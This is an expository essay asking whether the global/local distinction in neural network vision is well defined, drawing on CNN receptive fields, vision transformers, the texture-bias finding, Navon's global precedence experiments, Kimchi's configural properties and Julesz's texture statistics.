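# Is the distinction between global and local features in neural network vision well defined?

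## What global and local mean in computer vision

Computer vision is the field that builds programs to extract information from images. One of its core tasks is image classification, which means naming the object in a photograph. Researchers often divide the evidence used for this task into local and global. Roughly, local evidence sits in a small part of the image, like the fur on a cat's back, and global evidence belongs to the object or image as a whole, like the cat's outline. A well-known claim is that neural networks recognise objects mostly by local texture, while people use global shape. These rough definitions are fine for conversation, but it is less clear whether they are exact enough for an experiment. That depends partly on what a network does with an image.

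### Images and classifiers

To a program, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels is stored as 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue at that point. If the photograph shows a cat on a sofa, nothing in the grid marks where the cat stops and the sofa begins, and a small movement of the camera can change every number.

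A classifier is a function that takes in this block and returns one score for each category. The category with the highest score is its answer. In the simplest kind, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, work through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1 on top, so the cat score is

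0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

A second set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9, and the score for "ship" falls between the other two, so the answer is "dog". In practice, a training procedure sets the weights. It starts from a large set of images with known labels, measures how badly the scores fit those labels (the "loss"), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

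This classifier is too weak for real photographs, but it already makes the word "global" awkward. It is global in the sense that every score depends on every pixel, yet each pixel's contribution is independent of the other pixels' values. The classifier also contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way, and the weights to match, leaves every score unchanged.

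### Convolutional networks and the receptive field

A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums, each layer working on the output of the one before. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), most of those sums draw only on a small neighbourhood of the layer's input. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a filter, which is a small block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and records the total. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so the output is a 28 by 28 grid, called an activation map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern.

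A layer has many filters. Six filters produce six maps, which the next layer treats much as the first layer treated the three colours. Ten filters of 5 × 5 × 6 weights turn these six maps into ten maps of 24 by 24. A simple non-linear step between the layers usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. After training, the filters of the first layer tend to respond to edges at particular angles and to pairs of opposing colours. Deeper layers are harder to interpret, but they tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

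This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. The second comes from each filter using the same weights at every position, so if the cat moves a little to the left, the responses in the feature maps move with it.

Most convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink the maps. The common version, max pooling, divides a map into 2 by 2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. In the lecture's example, a 4 by 4 map shrinks to 2 by 2, and its top left block, with two 1s above a 5 and a 6, becomes a single 6. The output no longer records where in the block the 6 was. Losing this position information makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the object. The last layers of the network turn the resulting maps into category scores.

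A unit is one of the numbers that a layer computes, for instance one entry in an activation map. Its receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. For a unit in the first layer, this is the square under the filter. If all filters are K pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, each further layer widens the field by K − 1 pixels, so after L layers it is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide. This growth is slow enough that, with filters 3 pixels wide, a network would need 112 layers for the field to span an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size.

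Pooling speeds this up, and so does moving a filter by more than one position at a time. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for a network without branches. Write k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on for the width of the filter or pooling block in each layer, and s₁, s₂, s₃ for the number of positions it moves at each step. The width of the receptive field is then

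r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

A 3 by 3 convolution, followed by 2 by 2 pooling in steps of two and another 3 by 3 convolution, gives a receptive field 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide. The two convolutions alone would give 5. The last convolution adds 4 pixels instead of 2 because, after pooling, neighbouring entries in the map are two pixels apart in the image.

For the final maps of full-sized networks, Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, the network that started the dominance of CNNs in 2012, and 212 pixels wide in its successor VGG-16. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the standard test subject in much of the work on texture and shape, the field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. A unit near the output of ResNet-50 can therefore draw on most or all of the picture, even though every filter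 in the network is small. The receptive field includes every pixel that can affect a unit, but Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with a noticeable influence fill only a fraction of it.

### Vision transformers

Since about 2021, the transformer, originally designed for language processing, has replaced the convolutional network in much of computer vision. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed how to apply it to images with very few changes. The paper's vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 color channels), multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights, and then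 processes the resulting vector the way a language model processes a word.

A set of patches carries no information about their layout, so the network adds a position embedding to each patch's vector. This embedding is a set of learned numbers that corresponds to the patch's place in the sequence. At the start of training, the embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional arrangement, so the network has to learn from data that patch 15, for example, lies directly below patch 1.

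Patches exchange information through attention. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Attention and Transformers*, set out the calculation. From each patch's vector the network computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update patch i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every patch j, which gives a similarity score for each pair, and converts the scores into positive weights a that add up to one. The new vector for patch i is the weighted mixture of all the values:

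yᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

A patch on the cat's ear can thus receive information from a patch on its tail in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect the two. Each layer consists of a round of attention followed by a small network that processes each patch separately. The smallest model in the paper has 12 such layers and the largest has 32. An additional vector, which belongs to no patch, passes through all the layers with the patch vectors, and the model computes the category scores from that vector's final state.

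Dosovitskiy and colleagues call the attention layers "global" and the patch-by-patch layers "local", and they note that a convolutional network has locality built into every layer. This usage is clear, but it concerns which parts of the image can influence which units. If training produced attention weights that fell almost entirely on neighbouring patches, the attention layers would still be global in this sense.

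The built-in locality of convolutional networks seems to help when training data are limited. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed the convolutional networks.

### Texture, shape and a large H made of small S's

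For years, the usual account of convolutional networks was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, and so recognize objects by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) challenged this account with a "texture hypothesis" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent of the time. A 2019 Quanta Magazine article gave the popular version of the result in its headline, *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Researchers are still working on ways to measure and strengthen these networks' preference for shape, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

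The claim matters for explaining a network's decisions, because an explanation that cites an animal's outline is wrong if the score came from its skin. It also affects how far a network can be trusted, since one that relies on texture may do well on ordinary photographs and fail when lighting, noise or an unusual surface changes the texture. Such failure is typical of a shortcut, a decision rule that works only under the usual conditions. The claim also matters in neuroscience, where some researchers use convolutional networks as models of human vision.

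The claim contains two contrasts, texture against shape and local against global, and it is not obvious that they are the same distinction. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. Neither definition refers to size. But Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that "you can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," which would make size the only difference between them.

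A single picture is enough to show how the possible meanings of "global" and "local" differ. The psychologist David Navon used pictures of this type to test whether people identify a whole figure faster than its parts.

```
S   S
S   S
S   S
SSSSS
S   S
S   S
S   S
```

Most people would agree that the H is global here and the S's are local. They could have any of five reasons for it.

- **Level:** the H is the upper level of a pattern, and the figures at the lower level are the S's that compose it.
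- **Relation among parts:** the H consists in how the S's stand to one another, in two upright columns with a bar between them, and no S has that property alone.
- **Size:** the H extends over a large part of the image, and each S covers a small one.
- **Joint dependence:** one or two small pieces of the picture do not settle which letter the S's form, so a viewer or a network has to combine several.
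- **Position-free statistics:** a count of the S's, or of the strokes at each angle, ignores where things are and would come out the same if the seventeen S's lay scattered at random, so it cannot capture the H.

All five reasons pick out the same letter in this picture, but they can disagree in other images. If the figure were printed at the size of a postage stamp in the corner of a poster, the H would be small but still the upper level of its pattern. A clear blue sky can fill most of a photograph, yet one small piece of it is enough to show that it is blue.

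## Gestalt psychology: upper levels of a pattern and relations among its parts

Psychologists debated wholes and parts long before image classifiers existed, and their debate produced definitions for two of these senses: the level of a figure in a pattern, and the relation among parts. Structuralists, among them Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener, held that perception starts from separate local sensations, and that people see objects because experience has taught them which sensations go together. Gestalt psychologists, led by Max Wertheimer, Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, denied that perception starts from independent pieces. *Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm* (Kimchi, 1992) quotes Wertheimer's claim that "what takes place in each single part already depends upon what the whole is".

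Wertheimer's view goes further than the idea that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Christian von Ehrenfels had pointed out in 1890 that a melody is more than its notes, which he explained by a quality added to them. Wertheimer rejected this added quality. On Ehrenfels's account, a viewer of the large H made of small S's perceives seventeen S's plus a quality of H-ness. On Wertheimer's account, an S in the middle row is part of the crossbar from the start, and it would have a different character in a different figure.

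It is hard to see what experiment would decide between these accounts, partly because their terms were unclear. According to *Gestalt Theory Rearranged*, Wertheimer himself complained that "part", "whole" and "intrinsic determination" had been the subject of endless discussion. The school lost influence in the 1950s and 1960s, and *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) attributes this largely to its failure to define its terms precisely or derive testable predictions from them. Later researchers turned to operational definitions, which tie a term to a procedure and a measurable result.

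### Navon's hierarchy

*Forest Before Trees* (Navon, 1977) gives the best-known definition of globality. Navon treats a scene as a hierarchy in which each unit consists of smaller units in some spatial arrangement. A feature is more global the higher it stands in this hierarchy. In a face, the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth is more global than the shape of an eye.

Navon's own example is a picture of a crescent and a star inside a frame. He describes the stages of seeing it roughly like this:

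```
L(blob 1, frame)
L(R(blob 2, blob 3), frame)
L(R(crescent, star), frame)
```

L stands for the position of the figure within the frame, and R for the position of its two pieces relative to each other. The viewer first sees only a blob in a certain place, then two blobs in a certain relation, and finally a crescent and a star. Navon's hypothesis of global precedence is that perception generally works down the hierarchy in this way, so that a scene is "decomposed rather than built up".

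The definition requires both features to belong to actual units of the hierarchy, and it does not depend on their size. To find out whether feature x is more global than feature y, Navon proposes trying to draw hierarchies in which x stands above y and others in which y stands above x. If only one kind can be drawn, the order is clear. By this test, the outline of a cat is more global than the outline of its ear. The cat's ear and the leg of a sofa have no order because neither contains the other.

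In his experiments, Navon needed figures with an indisputable hierarchy and two levels that were equally familiar and equally complex. He also needed each level to be unpredictable from the other. Large letters made of small letters meet these requirements, because the same H and S can appear at either level in any combination.

In the experiment that most later work copied, fourteen students saw a compound letter for 40 milliseconds in one of the four quadrants of a screen, and then a mask of dots. In one half of the session they had to report whether the large letter was an H or an S, and in the other half they had to report the small letters. The level they were supposed to ignore showed either the same letter, the other letter, or a neutral rectangle. The average response times in milliseconds were:

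| Letter to report | Neutral figure at the other level | Same letter at the other level | Conflicting letter at the other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 462 | 471 | 477 |
| Small | 573 | 581 | 664 |

Students reported the large letter about a tenth of a second sooner than the small ones. A conflicting large letter delayed reports of the small ones by more than 80 milliseconds, and did so for all fourteen students, but conflicting small letters made no reliable difference to reports of the large one.

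Navon had already found something similar when people were not trying to read the figures. Participants listened to the spoken names of letters and pressed a key for each while compound letters flashed in front of them. Only the large letter affected their speed. All but three participants missed the small letters and said afterwards that the figures may have been made of dots or blocks. When Navon showed single letters of the same small size, they did interfere, so the small letters in the figures were not simply too small to read.

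Another of his experiments used squares instead of letters. Each pattern had nine squares in three clusters of three. The squares in each cluster formed a small triangle, and the three clusters formed a large one. Two patterns could differ in the direction of the large triangle or of the small ones. When people saw the patterns one after the other, they detected 88 percent of the differences at the upper level and 72 percent of those at the lower level. When they saw the patterns together, they detected 80 and 54 percent. This comparison is cleaner than the one with letters because the property compared, the orientation of a triangle of three units, is the same at both levels.

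### Global advantage and its limits

Kimchi insists on distinguishing global advantage from global precedence, which much of the later literature blurred together. Global advantage is the finding that people respond faster to the upper level, or that the upper level interferes more. Global precedence is one of several explanations for that finding, and it holds that the upper level becomes available earlier while the percept is forming. Jeff Miller proposed in 1981 that information from the two levels arrives at the same time and that the later process of choosing a response favours the upper one. Navon softened the global precedence hypothesis in *The forest revisited* (1981), claiming that, other things being equal, global structure is available earlier than local features, without requiring local processing to wait for global processing to finish.

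Which level people find faster can depend on visual angle, the share of the field of view that a figure takes up (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees). Navon's compound letters were about three degrees tall. In 1979, Ronald Kinchla and Jeremy Wolfe varied the height between 4.8 and 22.1 degrees and asked people to search for a target letter that could appear at either level. People found the large letter faster when it was under about seven degrees tall, and the small ones faster when it was taller. Kinchla and Wolfe concluded that the visual system processes figures of a certain size first, and larger and smaller ones afterwards. If so, the difference in speed comes from the letters' size and not from their level in the hierarchy. However, Kimchi cites later work by Marvin Lamb and Lynn Robertson in which the crossover point moved with the range of sizes in the experiment.

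Distance from the centre of gaze could also explain the reversal. Eyesight is sharpest at the centre, and in an ordinary compound letter some of the small letters lie closer to it than the contours of the large letter do. This advantage for the small letters grows with the size of the figure. Navon and Joel Norman therefore built large C's and O's with all their elements along the rim, at equal distances from the centre, and found a global advantage at both 2 and 17.25 degrees.

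That result answered one objection to the effect, but the same 1983 study strengthened another, that the effect is due to size. Navon and Norman compared responses to each level with responses to a single character the size of one element. People responded faster to the large figure than to the single character, and about as fast to the elements as to the single character. If being at a lower level of a hierarchy itself slowed responses, people should have taken longer to respond to an element than to the same small character on its own. They did not, which suggests that people simply take in larger things sooner. One explanation for this appeals to channels in the visual system that respond to coarse or fine detail. But two years earlier, Navon had used a single small letter as a control and ruled out relative size as the explanation. The evidence on size is therefore mixed, even within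 Navon's own work.

The difficulty arises partly because the whole of a pattern is always larger than its elements. Navon saw this in 1977 and suggested a way around it. In his patterns of nine squares, a cluster was three times as wide as a square, and the whole pattern was nine times as wide as a square. If two such patterns are shown side by side, and the squares of the first are four times as wide as those of the second, a cluster in the first is as wide as 12 of the smaller squares, while the whole second pattern is as wide as only 9. A lower-level figure is then larger than an upper-level one. Navon does not mention that his own test for drawing hierarchies would not order these two figures, because neither contains the other. He has to compare them by their depth in two separate hierarchies.

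The global precedence effect depends on the viewer as well as the figure. In *The global precedence effect in English and Korean native speakers* (2018), English speakers showed the effect with Roman and Thai letters but not with Korean ones, while Korean speakers showed it only with Thai letters. Reading habits might explain the difference, and the researchers propose that Korean readers process letters more analytically. This matters for the definition because a letter's place in a compound figure doesn't depend on who is looking at it, whereas the speed of the response does. Researchers still use the method to compare groups of people, most recently in *Global Precedence Persists in Dyslexia* (Hung, Wang and Chen, 2026), which reports on young Mandarin speakers and Chinese characters.

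### When the lower level is a part and when it is a texture

Ruth Kimchi and Stephen Palmer doubted the assumption, shared by everyone else in this debate, that a pattern an experimenter draws with two levels also has two levels for the viewer. In *Form and Texture in Hierarchically Constructed Patterns* (1982), they varied the number of elements and their size relative to the whole, and asked people which figures looked alike.

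A triangle made of small triangles can be enlarged in two ways. One scales up the whole figure, so the number of small triangles stays the same and each one grows. The other enlarges only the outline and fills it with more small triangles of the original size and spacing. People judged the scaled-up version more similar to the original when the original had few small triangles, but
preferred the version with added triangles when it had many. In theLatter case, they seem to have treated the small triangles as a material, much as a larger piece of cloth with the same weave looks more like the original than a magnified piece does.

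In another test, people compared a standard figure with two others, one with the same elements in a different arrangement and one with different elements in the same arrangement. They chose the figure with the same elements when the patterns had few elements, and the one with the same arrangement when the patterns had many. They also preferred the description "triangles arranged to form a triangle" for a pattern with few elements and "a triangle made of triangles" for one with many.

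When Kimchi and Palmer systematically varied the number of elements, the switch came at about seven, plus or minus two. Kimchi (1990), in *Children's Perceptual Organisation of Hierarchical Visual Patterns*, repeated the comparisons with children and found the switch at the same number, even in three-year-olds. The H made of seventeen S's and Navon's compound letters all have well over that number of elements.

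James Pomerantz had independently made a similar distinction. In what he called Type P patterns, only the position of the elements matters to the overall form. For example, if an H is made of S's, one could replace the S's with dots and still have the same H. In Type N patterns, the nature of the elements matters as well.

Similarity judgements don't show how people process the figures, so the next study measured reaction times. It used Wendell Garner's method for testing whether two properties are separable or integral. Participants sort figures by one property as fast as they can, under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the other property stays fixed. In the correlated condition, it varies in step with the relevant one, so it could help. In the orthogonal condition, it varies independently, so it can only distract. Colour and shape are separable, because people sort by colour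 equally fast in all three conditions. The height and width of a rectangle are integral, because people sort faster than in the baseline condition when the two vary together and slower when they vary independently.

Kimchi and Palmer (1985), in *Separability and Integrality of Global and Local Levels of Hierarchical Patterns*, applied this test to the two levels of a pattern. Their first figures were squares and wide rectangles, filled with either a checkerboard of small squares or a grating of upright bars. The many-element versions had 15 to 85 elements. The few-element versions had 3 to 7 and looked like magnified pieces of the many-element ones. In one experiment, participants sorted the figures by "form" or "texture". In the next, different participants sorted the same figures by the shape of the whole or the shape of the elements. Two further experiments repeated both tasks with new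 figures of 4 or 16 elements. The table gives the statistically reliable changes from the baseline in milliseconds.

| Task | Few elements: gain when correlated | Few elements: loss when orthogonal | Many elements: gain when correlated | Many elements: loss when orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form or texture, first set | 12 | 20 | none | none |
| Shape of whole or of elements, first set | 9 | 16 | none | 19 |
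| Form or texture, second set | none overall | 21 | none | none |
| Shape of whole or of elements, second set | 8 | 17 | none | 19 |

These effects are small compared with response times of around 400 milliseconds, and each experiment had only 12 or 16 participants. The losses were still almost the same with both sets of figures. The gain was less consistent, appearing in the third experiment only when the elements had the same shape as the whole.

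When a pattern has few elements, people cannot attend to one of its two levels and ignore the other, just as they cannot with the height and width of a rectangle. This is presumably because the elements are parts of the form. When a pattern has many elements and people are told to judge its texture, the levels are as independent as shape and colour. But the same many-element patterns produced interference when people were told to judge the shape of the elements. The result therefore depends on whether the viewer treats a pattern such as a checkerboard as a texture or as many small squares.

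Kimchi and Palmer use "texture" to mean the way people treat elements in bulk, when no single element counts as a figure. They do not define it by any list of statistics. Work on texture perception, such as Bela Julesz's theory of "textons", concerns what people extract from elements seen this way.

The result weakens the usual interpretation of Navon's experiment. If the small letters in a compound letter serve as texture, the large letter may take precedence because it is a figure and they are not, regardless of their levels in the hierarchy. The result also matters for the claim that networks use local texture where people use global shape, because that claim treats "local" and "texture" as if they went together. In a photograph of a cat, the hairs and the eyes are both at a lower level than the outline of the head, but the many hairs work as texture while the two eyes work as parts. A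 classifier that relied on the eyes would be using local shape, so it would be wrong to call it texture-biased.

Later experiments tracked how perception of the two kinds of pattern develops over fractions of a second. Kimchi's *Relative Dominance of Holistic and Component Properties in the Perceptual Organization* describes a method in which people see one figure briefly (the prime) and then decide whether two further figures are the same as each other. They answer faster if the pair resembles what they have already extracted from the prime, so varying the prime's duration shows when they extract its elements and when its overall configuration. After many-element primes of 40 or 90 milliseconds, people were faster with pairs that shared the prime's configuration. At 190 and 390 milliseconds they were faster with pairs that shared its elements, and by 690 the difference was gone. After few-element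 primes, they were faster with pairs that shared the elements from 40 to 190 milliseconds, though there were signs of a weak early representation of the whole, and at 390 there was no difference. These results are evidence for something like global precedence when a pattern has many small elements, and against it when a pattern has a few large ones.

### Configural properties

So far "global" has meant a place in a hierarchy. Kimchi's main proposal in 1992 was to distinguish this from configural properties, which the Gestalt psychologists had cared about more. A configural property, which she called "wholistic", depends on how parts are related and belongs to none of the parts alone. Closure and symmetry are standard examples. She illustrated the difference with a face. To compare an upper level with a lower one, researchers can ask whether people notice the roundness of the face before the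 roundness of the eyes. For configural properties, the question is whether people notice how the eyes, nose and mouth are arranged before they notice the parts themselves.

The compound letters cannot answer the latter question, because the parts of the letter H in the relevant sense are two uprights and a crossbar, not the small S's. The relevant difference between a whole and its parts also isn't size. For example, a square is closed although none of its sides is, and it would be odd to explain this by saying that the square is bigger than its sides.

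Wagemans and colleagues use simple figures to show how such properties arise. A single dot has only a location. Two dots also have a distance and an angle between them, which neither dot has alone. Two line segments may in addition be parallel, cross, or meet in a T, and three can enclose an area. There is no limit to the relations that count under this definition, including ones that people presumably don't use to recognise each other, such as the ratio between the width of a person's left pupil and the width of their mouth. The definition is therefore far too broad to describe what viewers use, and it needs a test to pick out the relations that matter to them.

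Pomerantz, Lawrence Sager and Robert Stoever described one such test in 1977. A viewer sees several items and has to find the odd one out. In the left-hand display below, the items are single brackets. The right-hand display adds the same closing bracket to every item.

```
(    (          ()    ()

(    )          ()    ))
```

The added bracket is the same everywhere, so it carries no information. Such additions normally slow people down. For example, they take longer to find BC among AC's than B among A's. But adding the bracket makes them faster, which Pomerantz and his colleagues called a configural superiority effect. An opening and a closing bracket are mirror images and look quite similar, but "()" is symmetrical and nearly closed, while "))" is two parallel curves.

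The effect is larger with slanted lines. Viewers look for the line that leans the opposite way from the rest. When the experimenter adds the same right-angled corner to every line, some of the lines become triangles and the others arrows, and people find the odd one more than twice as fast. The advantage disappears if the experimenter shifts the corner slightly so that it no longer forms these figures with the line. This control matters because the displays contain the same pieces and differ only in how those pieces are related.

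In Garner's sorting test with the four bracket pairs "((", "()", ")(" and "))", people could not ignore one bracket while judging the other, as with integral dimensions. But they gained nothing when the two brackets varied together, and they did better when the task required both brackets than when it required only one. Garner and Pomerantz took these results as evidence of a third type of dimension, called configural, in which people respond to the symmetry or parallelism of the pair and hardly at all to the separate curves.

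There is a deflationary reading of all this. Perhaps a triangle and an arrow are just easier to tell apart than two slanted lines, as red and green are easier to tell apart than two shades of red, and the relation among the parts is no explanation. To meet this objection, Maria Lasaga and Kimchi measured how easily people distinguish the parts and then checked whether the same order held for the wholes. The figures were four arrangements of four lines each:

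| | Vertical and horizontal lines | Diagonal lines |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | square | diamond |
| Crossing | plus | X |

Kimchi reports that people tell a square, a diamond, a plus and an X apart by a configural property, whether the figure is closed or crossing, more than by the orientation of its lines. When the lines are shown singly, the two diagonals are the hardest pair to tell apart, and the easiest way to sort the lines is to group the vertical with the horizontal and the diagonals with each other. Judging by the lines alone, a square and a diamond should be easy to tell apart because they have no line orientation in common, and a diamond and an X should be harder because they consist of the same diagonals. But the two hardest pairs were square against diamond and plus against X, which differ in their lines and share the configural property. Telling a square from a plus was as easy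 as telling it from an X, so a difference in the lines added nothing once the configural property differed. The easiest way to sort the four figures was into closed and crossing ones.

A diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, which could explain why people confuse the two. Kimchi and Bloch therefore repeated the experiment in 1998 with curved lines, combined so that figures with the same configural property were not rotations of each other. They obtained similar results.

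In a single experiment in 1994, Kimchi showed that level and configuration can be separated. Participants sorted hierarchical patterns by their upper or lower level. The figures at each level differed either in closure, which is a configural property, or only in the orientation of their lines.

| | Upper level differs in closure | Upper level differs in line orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level differs in closure | both levels equally fast | both levels equally fast |
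| Lower level differs in line orientation | upper level faster | upper level faster |

The upper level had an advantage only when line orientation was the best cue for telling the small figures apart. When the small figures differed in closure, people sorted them as quickly as the large ones. In 1999, Shihui Han, Glyn Humphreys and Lin Chen found a milder effect with arrows and triangles. The global advantage remained for closure but was much weaker than for orientation.

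A configural property can thus be arbitrarily local. The ring of a cat's iris is small and low in the picture's hierarchy, but its closure is still a relation among its arcs. A network that detected only that ring would be local in Navon's sense and sensitive to configuration in Kimchi's. The opposite combination is also possible, since the overall orientation of a long object is an upper-level property that may not require comparing distinct parts.

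### Disputes over units and order

Navon rejected the idea that his effect was an artefact of small, numerous elements. In *How many trees does it take to make a forest?* (1983), he measured how fast people detect differences at either level of very sparse patterns. The upper level had an advantage in triangular patterns, but size could explain it. The advantage was larger in rectangular patterns, where size did not explain it and neither the number of elements nor their spacing made a difference. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that having few elements removes the effect, although Kimchi's comparisons suggest that the shape of the whole and the demands of the task also matter.

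He also replied more generally that if people see the small letters as mere texture, this may be a consequence of global precedence, because the viewer has dealt with the whole and has not yet got to the elements. Kimchi answers that this does not explain patterns with few elements, which have the same two levels but whose elements people see as parts.

Navon came to think that relative size was not a separate factor from the distinction between global and local. Wagemans and colleagues quote his later view that it is "an inherent concomitant of part–whole relationship". They agree when "global" refers to a higher-level unit, since a whole cannot be smaller than its parts. But they argue that size is irrelevant when "global" refers to a relation among the elements, and that distinguishing a face from its features by size misses what makes it a face.

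Another dispute is whether the visual system must register a figure's components before their configuration. Kimchi argues that it need not, even though a configuration cannot exist without components, while components can exist without a configuration. Calling closure "emergent" describes the figure on the page and leaves open whether the visual system computes closure from the separate lines or detects it directly, without ever representing the lines as such. Wagemans and colleagues accept that wholes tend to dominate parts in perception, but they do not think that this fixes the order of processing, and they note that the dominance varies with the figure and the task. Similarly, a neural network with small receptive fields in its early layers and large ones in its later layers has a built-in order of computation, but that order does not settle which properties determine its answers.

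Levels in Navon's definition exist only relative to units, and he had no general procedure for finding the units. He wrote in 1977 that clear-cut measures of globality would have to wait for a better idea of how people decompose a scene, and that until then some Gestalt laws and "a pinch of common sense" would have to do. Common sense is enough for an H made of S's. But two sensible people may draw different hierarchies for a photograph of a cat on a sofa, and a computer that cuts the photograph into square patches uses no hierarchy. One patch may hold half an ear and some of the cushion behind it. Navon's definition does not make that patch local, even though it is small, because it is not a unit in any hierarchy of the scene.

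## Texture as image statistics

When people see many small triangles as a texture, they no longer see any single triangle as a figure. Texture researchers describe the texture with statistics, numbers such as the average brightness of an image or the share of its pixels that are black. A program can compute statistics from any grid of pixels, so unlike Navon's levels, they do not require anyone to divide a scene into units. However, some statistics determine the whole picture even though they do not depend on the position of any pixel. This complicates the seemingly exact meaning that statistics give to the idea that texture does not depend on where things are.

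*Textures as Probes of Visual Processing* (Victor, Conte and Chubb, 2017) defines a visual texture as an ensemble of images in which each sample is typical of the rest, as a small swatch of cloth is typical of the whole bolt. An ensemble is a large collection of images with a way of drawing samples from it. Formally, averaging a statistic over all places in a single image must give the same result as averaging it at one place over all images in the ensemble. An ensemble that meets this condition is called ergodic.

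A texture must have the same statistics everywhere, so in principle it is infinite, or at least comes from a procedure that can fill an area of any size. Photographs of faces don't meet this requirement, because the upper halves have different statistics from the lower halves. A regular grid of letters meets it only if the set of images includes the grid in every starting position. Otherwise the letters and gaps would always fall in the same places, and the statistics would vary with position.

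Geirhos and colleagues use a similar definition. Under both definitions, the fur on a cat's flank can be a texture but the whole cat cannot. Neither definition specifies which statistics to compute.

### First-, second- and third-order statistics

The order of a statistic is the number of pixels it measures jointly. Bela Julesz, who began the statistical study of texture perception at Bell Laboratories in 1962, explained the orders with a thought experiment on a black and white image. Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, expresses the experiment in formulas.

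Suppose someone throws single points onto the image at random. The share that land on black is the first-order statistic, which is simply the proportion of black. Next they throw a stick of a certain length, always pointing in the same direction. The share of throws in which both ends land on black is a second-order statistic, and there is one for every length and direction. Triangles give the third-order statistics in the same way. For an image with C columns and R rows, let p(c, r) be 1 if the pixel is black and 0 if it is white. The second-order statistic for a stick that reaches n pixels across and m pixels down is then

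s₂(n, m) = (1/CR) · Σ p(c, r) · p(c + n, r + m)

The sum runs over all pixels, and everything outside the image counts as white. A third-order statistic multiplies each term by the value of a third pixel.

A photograph has the same first-order statistics as its pixels in random order. Second-order statistics can reveal a regular pattern such as stripes. If black and white stripes are each five pixels wide, two pixels ten apart across the stripes always have the same colour. But statistics of every order leave out where in the image the pixels were sampled.

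### Julesz's conjecture and the textons

People notice some differences between textures at once and others only after a careful search. In 1973 Julesz and his co-workers conjectured that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if they have the same first-order statistics, which describe single points, and the same second-order statistics, which describe pairs of points. The idea was that fast vision can do only limited computation, and an image contains far more triples of points than pairs.

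Fields of letters supported the conjecture. In one example, a field of upright A's borders a field of upside-down A's in the same arrangement. Turning a letter by 180 degrees swaps the two ends of every stick, so the number of sticks with both ends on black stays the same. People usually do not see the border between the two fields at a glance, although an upright A looks quite different from an inverted one.

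The best-known counterexample came from Julesz's own laboratory. Julesz, Gilbert and Victor (1978), in *Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics*, described textures that people tell apart without effort even though the textures agree up to the third order. To make one of them, a program colours the first row and the first column by tossing a coin for each pixel. It then fills in the rest so that every block of 2 by 2 pixels contains an even number of black ones. For the other texture, every block must contain an odd number. These small samples start from the same coin tosses:

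```
even            odd

# . . # #       # . . # #
. # # . .       . . # # .
. # # . .       . # # . .
# . . # #       # # . . #
```

In the even texture, each row is either a copy of the first row or its negative, which produces rectangles with straight edges. The odd texture breaks up these rectangles, although large matching samples of the two textures have three quarters of their pixels in common.

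Three pixels of a block don't reveal the rule, because the fourth can always make the total even or odd. On average, any three pixels in either texture take each of their eight possible colourings equally often, as they would if each pixel were coloured by a coin flip. Telling the textures apart requires considering four pixels jointly.

Julesz gave up the conjecture and, in *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons* (Julesz, 1981), proposed that people distinguish textures at a glance by the density of a few conspicuous local features, which he called textons. The three kinds he listed were colour, elongated blobs such as line segments, and the ends of those blobs. The theory requires only first-order statistics, computed over textons instead of pixels.

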